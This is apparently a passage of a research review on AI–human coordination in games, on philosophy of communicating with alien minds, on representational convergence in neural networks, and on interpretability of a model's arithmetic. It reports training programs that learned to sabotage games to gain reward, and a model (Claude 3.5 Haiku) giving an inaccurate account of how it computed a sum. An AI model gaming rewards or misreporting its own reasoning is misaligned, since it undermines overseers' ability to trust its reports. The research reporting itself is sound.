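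Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each program's own way of playing would have predicted the human partners' actions. The self-play programs were poor predictors, and the human models were decent ones. In effect, a self-play program plays as if its partner were another copy of itself, so it fails for the same reason that simulation fails between very different minds. Carroll and colleagues solved the problem by giving the program a better model of its partner, without having to make the program itself more like a person.

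### Unfamiliar kitchens or clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the 2019 result unlikely but did not rule it out. The human model played more erratically than a self-play partner, so a program that trained with it met a wider range of situations. Perhaps the program needed only that variety, and any erratic partner would have worked.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found good evidence for this explanation. They trained ten self-play programs separately and paired them with each other. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the programs averaged 163 points with their own copies but 59 with the others. The researchers then ran more self-play starting from situations that had arisen in the mixed pairs. The programs still trained only with copies of themselves, but the average score in mixed pairs rose to 140. In the divided kitchen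 it rose from 138 to 193, almost as high as with a copy.

Much of the trouble, then, came from programs that couldn't handle unexpected situations, such as a plate on the wrong counter. The experiment paired programs with each other, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the human partners' trouble in 2019 had the same cause. Still, the result weakens the case that a program must learn from human games in particular to be a good partner.

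Gessler and colleagues then made the game harder by letting only one cook see which soup to make. The self-play programs developed codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. When paired with partners they hadn't trained with, they repeatedly froze or delivered the wrong soup. Practice from unfamiliar starting points no longer solved the problem, because it doesn't teach a program what its partner's signals mean.

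### Diplomacy and the penalty for straying from human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. On each turn, all the players write orders for their units at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position, transport another across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. Only one player can win outright, but getting far without help is almost impossible. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they can only signal and recognise offers of cooperation through their moves.

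In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many for a program to check. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) nevertheless trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria.

In the seven-player version, by contrast, a program that had learned from human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and DORA underperformed when it joined six programs that had learned from human games. DORA had apparently found a stable way for seven players to treat each other that differed from the one people use.

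The 2022 program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a record of human behaviour. In its planning, each player tries to maximise

u − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, which gives a probability to each set of orders it might choose. The term u is the score that the player can expect from this policy, given what the others do. The anchor policy, τ, gives the probability that a human would choose each set of orders, as estimated by a model that learned to imitate recorded games. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the human one:

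KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over every possible set of orders *a*. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the player favours orders that people rarely give. λ sets the size of the penalty for playing unlike a human. If λ is zero, only the score matters, and if it is very large, the player imitates people.

For fixed expected scores, the policy that maximises the whole expression gives each option a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the option's expected score. Suppose that people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The program chooses B about 15% of the time with λ at 0.1, and about 94% of the time with λ at 0.01. The penalty lets the program depart from human habits when it has a good enough reason, but keeps it from doing so for tiny or imaginary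 gains.

When Diplodocus predicts what the players might do, it draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so that some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue the score. It then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the opening turn. The human games therefore mainly affect its predictions of other players, and its own play can be much less human.

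Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The score for each game was divided among the seven players, so an average player would get one seventh, or about 14%.

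| Program | How it used human games | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for unhuman play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some imagined players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents. The margins of error were large, with a standard error of about four percentage points for each version of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament therefore does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to luck. DORA, which was superhuman against one opponent, was about average in a game where it had to get along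 with six other players.

The penalty had to stay in place throughout training. Bakhtin and colleagues started another program from human play and then trained it by self-play without the penalty, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

A similar method worked in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired strangers of varied ability with either its programs or human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The programs did better overall, but the experts did better when the stranger was also an expert, probably because the training games came from a website that few experts use. Human conventions vary between groups, so a program that has learned from one group may work less well with another.

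### Learning to cooperate without human games

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a different approach called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play programs separately, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They also saved copies of each program from the start of training and from halfway through, which supplied beginners and mediocre cooks without extra training. They then froze all these partners and trained a new program to work with every one of them, so the new program had to do all the adapting.

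In a version of Overcooked with tomato soup, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various programs. Teams with the fictitious co-play program delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every alternative, including a program trained with a human model. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". The human model was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen, which put the program trained with it at somewhat of a disadvantage. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a model based on a few human games, but a model based on more games might have done better.

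Strouse and colleagues also found that, for learning to cooperate, variety in what the practice partners did was more useful than variety in how they were built. With a simulated human, the program made 10.6 deliveries per game if its practice partners included the beginners and mediocre cooks, and 4.7 if they were all fully trained. Varying the partners' neural networks, by giving some a memory and making some larger than others, helped only when the less skilled partners were missing.

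Separate training runs don't always produce very different partners. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore rewarded new programs for working well with their own copies and badly with the earlier ones. Some programs learned to cheat by putting a plate in a strange place and sabotaging the game if their partner didn't pick it up. The researchers stopped this by switching between the two kinds of partner mid-game without warning, so that a program could no longer tell when sabotage would be rewarded. A program trained on the resulting conventions did better with real people than human partners did.

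All these partners still had the same goal of scoring as many points as possible. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) set up a kitchen where onion soup was quicker to make than tomato soup, so every practice partner learned to make onion soup. When a partner who preferred tomatoes began to fill a pot with them, the fictitious co-play program added onions and ruined the soup. Yu and colleagues got better results by giving the practice partners hidden preferences, and people rated the resulting program as the most helpful.

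*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that self-play might do better if one program had to work in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues built a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens and used it to train a program in self-play. A rule such as "go to the third square from the left" is useless in the next kitchen, so the program had to learn more general habits, like getting out of the way.

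Eighty people played with this program and several others in two kitchens that it had not trained in. It scored higher than fictitious co-play and lower than E3T, both of which had trained in those kitchens. People rated it a better partner than E3T, and it collided with them less often than any other program did. Jha and colleagues suggest that it scored lower than E3T because it adapted to people even when their strategy was poor. In 100 other new kitchens, E3T and fictitious co-play scored nothing with other programs as partners.

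Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined variety in partners with variety in kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained six partners across many generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new program to work with all of these versions across many kitchens. During training, the new program also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what its partner does, so it had to learn something about its partner.

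After excluding both kitchens from its training, Zhang and colleagues tested the program with 73 people in the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. It scored significantly higher than all five rivals, including Jha and colleagues' program, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The comparison did not include E3T, the specialist that had the top score in 2025, so it does not show whether the new program would beat E3T.

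The researchers could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the program's internal state. With a fully trained partner, the program put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to supply more. With a beginner, it took the onion to another pot so that at least one soup would get started. The estimates for human partners loosely matched how much Overcooked experience those people reported. The program could predict human partners' movements better than chance, although it had never trained with a person.

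### Programs written by language models

A recent shortcut is to have a language model write the program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of a game and asked each to write a program that would cooperate with strangers. Each model could test and revise its program, but only by running it with a copy of itself as the partner. An earlier attempt with older models had failed even at simple tasks.

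This time the programs did very well in Gessler and colleagues' harder kitchens. In one of them, the cooks have to work out a code during the game, and wrong deliveries lose points. Ordinary self-play programs had scored 145 there with their copies and −81 with unfamiliar programs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their copies and 172 with programs it wrote in other, independent attempts. Programs written by different companies' models were also compatible with each other.

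Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a plain-language description of one Hanabi community's conventions. The models turned it into programs that cooperated with a bot following those conventions better than earlier methods did. The best results came from anchoring self-play to such a program, as Diplodocus anchored it to recorded games. This combination also achieved the highest scores with the bots of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which had learned from more than 100,000 human games. In this method, a page of written instructions can partly replace a large collection of recorded games.

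These tests used bots, so they are only indirect evidence about human partners. The language models had also learned from human writing beforehand, unlike DORA, which started from nothing.

### What the programs needed, and how far the results carry over

Each program that cooperated well had some way to deal with a partner unlike itself. Carroll and colleagues' program had a rough model of human play, and Diplodocus had a better one. The programs that learned without human games were trained with varied partners, varied kitchens or both. The Hanabi programs that language models wrote had a description of the conventions.

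None of these programs had a human cognitive architecture. Diplodocus combines neural networks that suggest orders and rate positions with a search through up to 30 likely options for each player. The Overcooked programs are fairly small neural networks, except for those written by language models, which are ordinary computer code. Their human partners didn't have to understand any of this. In Overcooked, it was usually enough to see where the other cook was going and what it was carrying.

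Small games make cooperation easier, partly because they have a fixed score that the program knows in advance. Someone who asks for help with a wedding or a business plan may not be able to say exactly what they want. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the score doesn't match how people approach a task, as with the ruined tomato soup, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of practice partners. The human studies in Overcooked were short, and the two most recent used only two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot able to help different people in different homes remains science fiction.

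The problem of conventions should carry over to larger tasks, because it doesn't depend on the size of the game. If several ways of cooperating are equally good, intelligence alone can't reveal which one a partner uses. A program has to find out from recordings, writing, instructions or the partner. Practice with varied partners can teach it to look for the partner's convention and adjust quickly, which may be enough in a kitchen with two pots. It would not be enough for a language, where a newcomer has thousands of arbitrary conventions to learn. A superintelligence could presumably learn them much faster than a person, but it would still need some contact with people or their writing.

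Skill at cooperation also does not show that a program shares its partners' goals. After the Diplomacy tournament, three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with, although its goal had been to win at the other players' expense.

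## Talking with aliens: whether very different minds could translate each other

Someone learning a foreign language must learn thousands of conventions, but can usually assume that its speakers talk about food, weather and each other. Beings from another planet might share no history with people, so philosophers and computer scientists have used imaginary aliens to ask whether two intelligent minds must share anything they could talk about.

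### Minsky's two principles

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1985) argued that people and aliens could converse if the aliens were willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He expected this similarity because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials.

Minsky argues from these limits that every intelligence needs symbols for things, causes and goals. He calls this the economics principle. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of them. A creature that saw each scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. Grouping features into things makes some of the combinations predictable. The idea of a cause helps the creature work out which actions will change what it sees, and the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time.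 Minsky finds traces of this in grammar, where nouns often stand for things and verbs for changes. English speakers even supply a subject for events that nobody performs, as in "it will soon start to rain".

Minsky's other principle, sparseness, holds that a few ideas are much simpler than any alternative that could do the same job, so a mind that develops by trying simple ideas first will eventually find them. His evidence comes from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite set of rules. They began listing every possible set of rules and watched what each machine did. Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky inferred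 that any machine with a similar but different way of counting must be much more complicated, so a developing mind would be unlikely to find it first.

Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose someone tries to remove the number 4 and decides that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once they make the other rules consistent, they have ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. Treating two different numbers as equal makes arithmetic useless for ordinary counting. If 139 equals 145, for example, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 equals 3. An alien's arithmetic would thus be either the same as ours or vastly more complicated, and a conversation could start there. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already drafted such a conversation, called Lincos, which begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social ideas.

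Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and the experiment leaves a lot open. It shows which behaviours are simple when written as rules for a Turing machine, but two humans decided which of them were interesting. Counting is only a small part of arithmetic, and most conversations are not about arithmetic. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He adds that people are poor judges of which of their ideas are simple, since even standing on two feet, which feels easy to them, might astonish some aliens.

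Minsky's most important concession is that communication may be infeasible with aliens who have evolved so far beyond people that their concerns are unintelligible to us. His arguments may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. A superintelligence might be well past those stages, so his arguments are weakest for the minds this report is about. Minsky hopes that people could still communicate with whatever such a mind uses to keep track of space and time. For example, a superintelligence running on finite hardware would have to budget its electricity, and people might be able to bargain with it over the supply without understanding what the electricity was for.

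Minsky thinks intelligent aliens would probably have memories, make plans and divide problems into subgoals, because these abilities are useful whatever the aliens' brains are made of. All three are broad features of the human architecture, so he is not claiming that architecture is irrelevant.

### Wittgenstein's lion

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. Many readers take him to mean that understanding a language depends on sharing a way of life with its speakers. In Wittgenstein's view, words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as warning, joking and consoling. On this reading, a lion's activities are so unlike ours that its words would mean little to us, even if it had concepts of things, causes and goals.

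Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, extends this reading to language models. A listener could match the lion's utterances to its actions and sort them into familiar categories, but Fenoglio thinks the listener would be projecting those categories onto the lion, not understanding it. He argues that this applies even more strongly to language models. A model produces human sentences, but it makes no commitments, has no stake in the conversation and never has to answer for what it has said. People judge whether its output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would be no different, because he regards taking part in a practice as a kind of standing, which no test of ability could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing.

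The lion is an imperfect comparison, however, because its words would come from a life that people don't share. A language model has taken its words from human life, so people already know how to use them. Fenoglio himself accepts that people can understand and use a model's output. His argument gives reason to doubt that a model means anything by its sentences or can be responsible for them, but not that it can interact with people.

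Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, thinks the usual reading of Wittgenstein's remark about the lion is mistaken. Wittgenstein held that people could not call noises a language if they could never learn to understand them, so he is unlikely to have meant that lions might have an unlearnable language. In an earlier version of the remark, the lion is an enigma because of its behaviour. Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein was rejecting the idea that understanding others means seeing what is going on inside their minds. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill its predecessor's cubs. If it announced this beforehand, people would know what it was thinking but would be no less baffled. Wittgenstein noted that people can be equally baffling to someone who has mastered their language, and gave Englishwomen as an example.

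Schroeder also uses a Monty Python sketch to separate understanding from prediction. A bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever someone says "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". His customers soon know exactly what he will do, but they still don't understand him. They might if they could see how the bag served one of his aims. Schroeder describes a more demanding kind of understanding, in which one person can imagine doing the same as another because they have similar tastes and values.

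People may never understand a superintelligence in the demanding sense of seeing the appeal of its goals, since its values could be nothing like theirs. But they don't need to share its values to explain what it does. Biologists don't share a male lion's motives, yet they can explain why he may kill the cubs when he takes over a pride. A lioness who loses her cubs is soon ready to mate again, which gives him a chance to father his own.

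### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether a completely untranslatable language would be a language at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973), he examines the popular idea that different cultures or periods have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience. He proposes that two speakers have different schemes only if neither's language can be translated into the other's. He also notes that writers tend to describe alien schemes in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, argued that Hopi and English could not be calibrated with each other, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

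A quick argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that people can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believes the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. He therefore looks for another way people could recognise a language they couldn't translate.

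Davidson considers two ways a language could embody an alien conceptual scheme: by organising the world or experience, or by fitting the evidence. Organising something means arranging the things in it, as people do with a closet, and a language that sorts experience into things like lost buttons and stubbed toes is already very like ours. As for fitting the evidence, Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. However, people have to translate a foreign sentence to say when it is true. An English speaker would say, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, which uses the English translation of the German sentence. Davidson concludes that people cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation, and so can make no sense of a true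 but untranslatable scheme.

He then turns to languages that people can partly translate. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had imagined a linguist who must work out an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, a task known as radical translation. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. As *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) explains, the word could refer to the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or a rabbit in a particular position. The linguist can't tell which meaning is right without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't learn what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean.

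Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which has an interpreter start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Suppose a ketch, a type of sailing boat, goes by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" a little differently rather than being mistaken about the boat. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) adds that the interpreter looks for something in the surroundings that both people are responding to, and takes the speaker's words to be about that. Since interpreters have to find broad agreement before they can find anything else, Davidson concludes that they could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from their own.

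Davidson's argument is strong as a claim about what people could recognise as language, but it is less reassuring about machines than it might seem. If two machines cooperated well on a task but failed whenever someone scrambled the signals between them, that would be good evidence that the signals carried information, even if nobody could translate them. Davidson could reply that speech also requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. But a superintelligence's messages to its copies could matter a great deal to people even if the messages didn't qualify as speech.

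Davidson also considers a case in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating. One way would be to send requests through the Saturnians and check whether the Plutonians carried them out. If the Plutonians kept doing so, it would be hard to deny that the Saturnians were conveying something. Similarly, an AI that people understand could act as an intermediary for one that they don't.

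### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have alien content, meanings that no existing human expression captures, and that people could still find ways to communicate with them. In their first example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, court rulings, traffic records and social media, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor may be a disease that has no name yet, or something that doesn't fit human categories such as disease or violence.

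In that case people at least know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have the factor. In the second example, which involves a map-making AI, people lose even that knowledge. The AI is free to improve its own methods, and it gradually adopts projections that seem unnatural to people. It uses unfamiliar geometries, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and gives its symbols meanings that depend on all the other symbols. Eventually people can no longer recognise its output as a map, let alone translate it.

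A follower of Quine and Davidson might say that radical translation would always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever object that interpreters might see that an alien is intelligent, has beliefs and desires, and sorts objects into categories, but find no human categories that match. They also object that radical translation might not even start, because it relies on the speaker having beliefs and desires, acting rationally or knowing things, and an AI might do none of these. Even an AI that produces the English sentence "Lucie is high risk" might be using those words to express alien content.

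Davidson could accept the first objection as long as the failures were local. He grants that one language may have words with no match in another, and says people can make sense of such gaps against a background of successful translation. The AI's unknown factor could be a gap of this kind, because people and the AI agree about the patients, the birds and the weather. The map-maker is a harder case for him, and also for Cappelen and Dever, who have to explain why its output still counts as a map. Perhaps people could test whether it does by giving a robot one of these maps and seeing whether it reached its destination.

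Where translation is impossible, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to communicate. The first, bridging, means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. Some bridges rely on overlap, as when a description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows but leaves out much of it. Other bridges take more work. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain but doesn't describe it, so "ouch" is neither true nor false. A listener who could deal only in statements could still treat it as "I am in pain", which would tell them most of what they needed to know even though it isn't a translation.

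Cappelen and Dever recommend interpreting an AI's content by asking what the content is for. They imagine an AI that helps guide the global economy and whose outputs stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. People don't normally mean anything like that by what they say, but they could interpret the outputs by looking at how the AI uses them to guide the economy.

The other way is integration, in which people acquire the alien content themselves. They might introduce a word, "gloobish", for the feature that makes an AI's red light flash. The word has to stand for the feature itself. If it just means "whatever makes the red light flash", people have gained a label but no new concept. People often acquire content from one another by deferring to experts, as when a patient picks up the name of a disease from a doctor. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to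 an AI in the same way, since deferring may require respect for someone who knows more, and an AI may not know anything in the human sense. If an AI's meanings depended on its interactions with other users of its language, people might acquire them by interacting with it for long enough. If they depended on conventions of trust and truthfulness, integration might be impossible. Researchers have nonetheless begun coining words for concepts inside language models, and grandmasters have begun studying chess concepts taken from a machine.

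Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about understanding talking lions, which resemble people in many relevant ways. They are less hopeful about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals. AI systems probably lack appetites and fears, but people train them to draw distinctions that people care about, such as between malignant and benign tumours. This common ground could shrink if a superintelligence began to choose its own tasks.

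Bridging also has a practical weakness, because an approximate match may not be good enough. Cappelen and Dever discuss a rule that no AI may injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. An AI without the concept of harm could not follow that rule as written, so its designers would have to find the nearest concept it had. An AI whose nearest concept covered broken bones but not grief would follow the rule in many cases and do terrible things in others.

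### Whether separately trained networks converge

If Minsky is right that useful ideas are few, neural networks that learn separately should come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks' internal representations approach a common model of reality as the networks grow and learn from more data, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures.

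Some striking evidence comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but each network assigns the numbers in its own way, so one network usually can't use another's embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a program that translates between networks' embeddings without examples of the same text embedded by both. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from one network and embeddings of a million different passages from another.

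Vec2vec converts each embedding into a shared intermediate form, then into an embedding for the other network. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that this network misclassifies as genuine. A translation could pass this test with the wrong meaning, for example if a passage about cooking became a convincing embedding of one about football. Vec2vec is therefore also trained to recover the original embedding when it translates there and back, and to preserve how close the passages' embeddings are to one another.

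Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested vec2vec on batches of 8,192 passages. Its translations from a network called Granite to one called GTR were closest to the correct embedding 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct embedding ranked about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. Vec2vec had trained on web users' questions and answers from Wikipedia, and it did about as well on tweets. On patient records, its success rate fell to 60% for this pair of networks and from 95% to 8% for another. The method also assumes that both networks represent text and that the researchers know its language.

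Pictures and text are further apart. Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = |A ∩ B| / k

A and B are the two sets of neighbours, and k is the size of each set, here 10. A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same in both networks.

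*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.135 with 1,024 images, meaning the networks agreed on between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million images to choose from, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours may be only roughly similar, and both networks pick them because there are no closer matches. In a large one, a vision network shown a car can find another car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks kept agreeing as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare the networks to animals with different senses, such as a tick, which perceives the world through temperature differences, and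 a bat, which perceives it through echoes.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much fine detail two networks must share before they count as having the same representation.

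Researchers can also overestimate how similar networks are when the networks are large. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that on some common measures, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by shuffling the data so that images no longer matched their captions, then measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. There was still significant similarity in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

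Koepke and colleagues also found that among recent language models, stronger ones no longer agreed more with vision networks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that networks of different types still agreed much less than networks of the same type. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that the agreement scores partly reflect how sensitive a language model is to the details of a particular caption.

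*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", which is fair for broad categories but not for fine detail. This roughly matches Minsky's expectation that minds would share simple ideas and differ on complicated ones. But the convergence is weak evidence about aliens, because all these networks learned from the same human world. People wrote the text and captions, took most of the photographs and chose what to photograph. Two networks may both have a category for cars because people build cars, photograph them and talk about them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise objects to inferring a single underlying reality from networks' convergence.

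### Decoding sperm whales

Sperm whales did not learn to communicate from people. They exchange codas, which are short patterned bursts of clicks. Researchers have recorded thousands of codas, but they lack a parallel text, a set of whale messages with known translations.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) argues that translation may be possible without any existing translations to learn from. The method is to compare many candidate translators and keep the one whose output is most plausible as a whole. A wrong translator may sometimes produce a sensible sentence, but over many messages it will also produce a lot of nonsense.

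A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that each wrong translator has a probability α of turning any given message into nonsense. If there are N wrong translators, the number that get through m messages without producing any nonsense is on average

N × (1 − α)^m

With a trillion wrong translators and α at 10%, the average number left after 400 messages is about 0.0000005, so almost certainly none remain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more careful versions of this for two simple models of language. Their results suggest that translation gets easier as a language's users have more in common with the translators, and as the language becomes more complex, because complexity gives a wrong translator more ways to go wrong.

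The method is close to Davidson's principle of charity, since it assumes that whales mostly say things that would make sense to people. It also has the weakness Cappelen and Dever identified. If whales often expressed alien content, even the best possible translator would produce apparent nonsense, and the method might reject that translator in favour of one that made the whales sound more human.

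So far the published findings concern the structure of the codas more than their meaning. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean and found 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, which the whales combine with gradual changes in timing and occasional extra clicks. This gives the whales nearly ten times as many distinguishable codas as researchers had recognised. Beguš and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, found that codas also differ in their sound frequencies, in ways that resemble human vowels. Such variety is encouraging for the theory, which works best with complex languages, but variety alone doesn't show that the codas form a language, because signals can have many distinguishable patterns and still convey very little.

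Whales breathe air, nurse their young and live in families, so they have more in common with people than a superintelligence might, but they can't help people translate between the two species. A superintelligence could learn human languages, as language models already have, and look for the closest way to express its own ideas in them. People would then need a way to check its translations.

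## A language model doing a sum: what it does and what it says it does

When a language model explains how it reached an answer, it translates its workings into human language, and researchers can sometimes check the translation. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answers 95, but when asked how it got there, it describes a method it didn't use.

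### Adding 36 and 59

Schoolchildren learn to add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel.

The path for the rough size starts from parts of the network that respond to each number's approximate size. They activate a part that responds to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates another part for sums near 92. The path for the last digit starts from parts that respond to how each number ends. They activate a part for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates another for sums ending in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

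The model needs both paths to get the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be close enough to pick out one of them. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also describes a path of intermediate precision that helps narrow the estimate.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But the one-word answer had come from the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do them because training kept adjusting the network towards right answers, without showing it a method.

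The network's architecture accounts for part of the method. A unit in the network adds up the signals that reach it and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose that someone wanted a unit that responds whenever two numbers add up to 5. If g(a) is the signal from the first number and h(b) is the signal from the second, then

(g(1) + h(4)) + (g(2) + h(3)) = (g(1) + h(3)) + (g(2) + h(4))

because both sides contain the same four signals. If the unit responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both totals on the left are high, so at least one total on the right must be high too. The unit will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A network built this way can't get from two numbers to their sum in one step. It needs something in between, such as the part that responds to a 6 and a 9.

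### How researchers traced the sum

A network is hard to read directly because each artificial neuron tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features", which often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. On average, only 235 features are active for each word or piece of a word.

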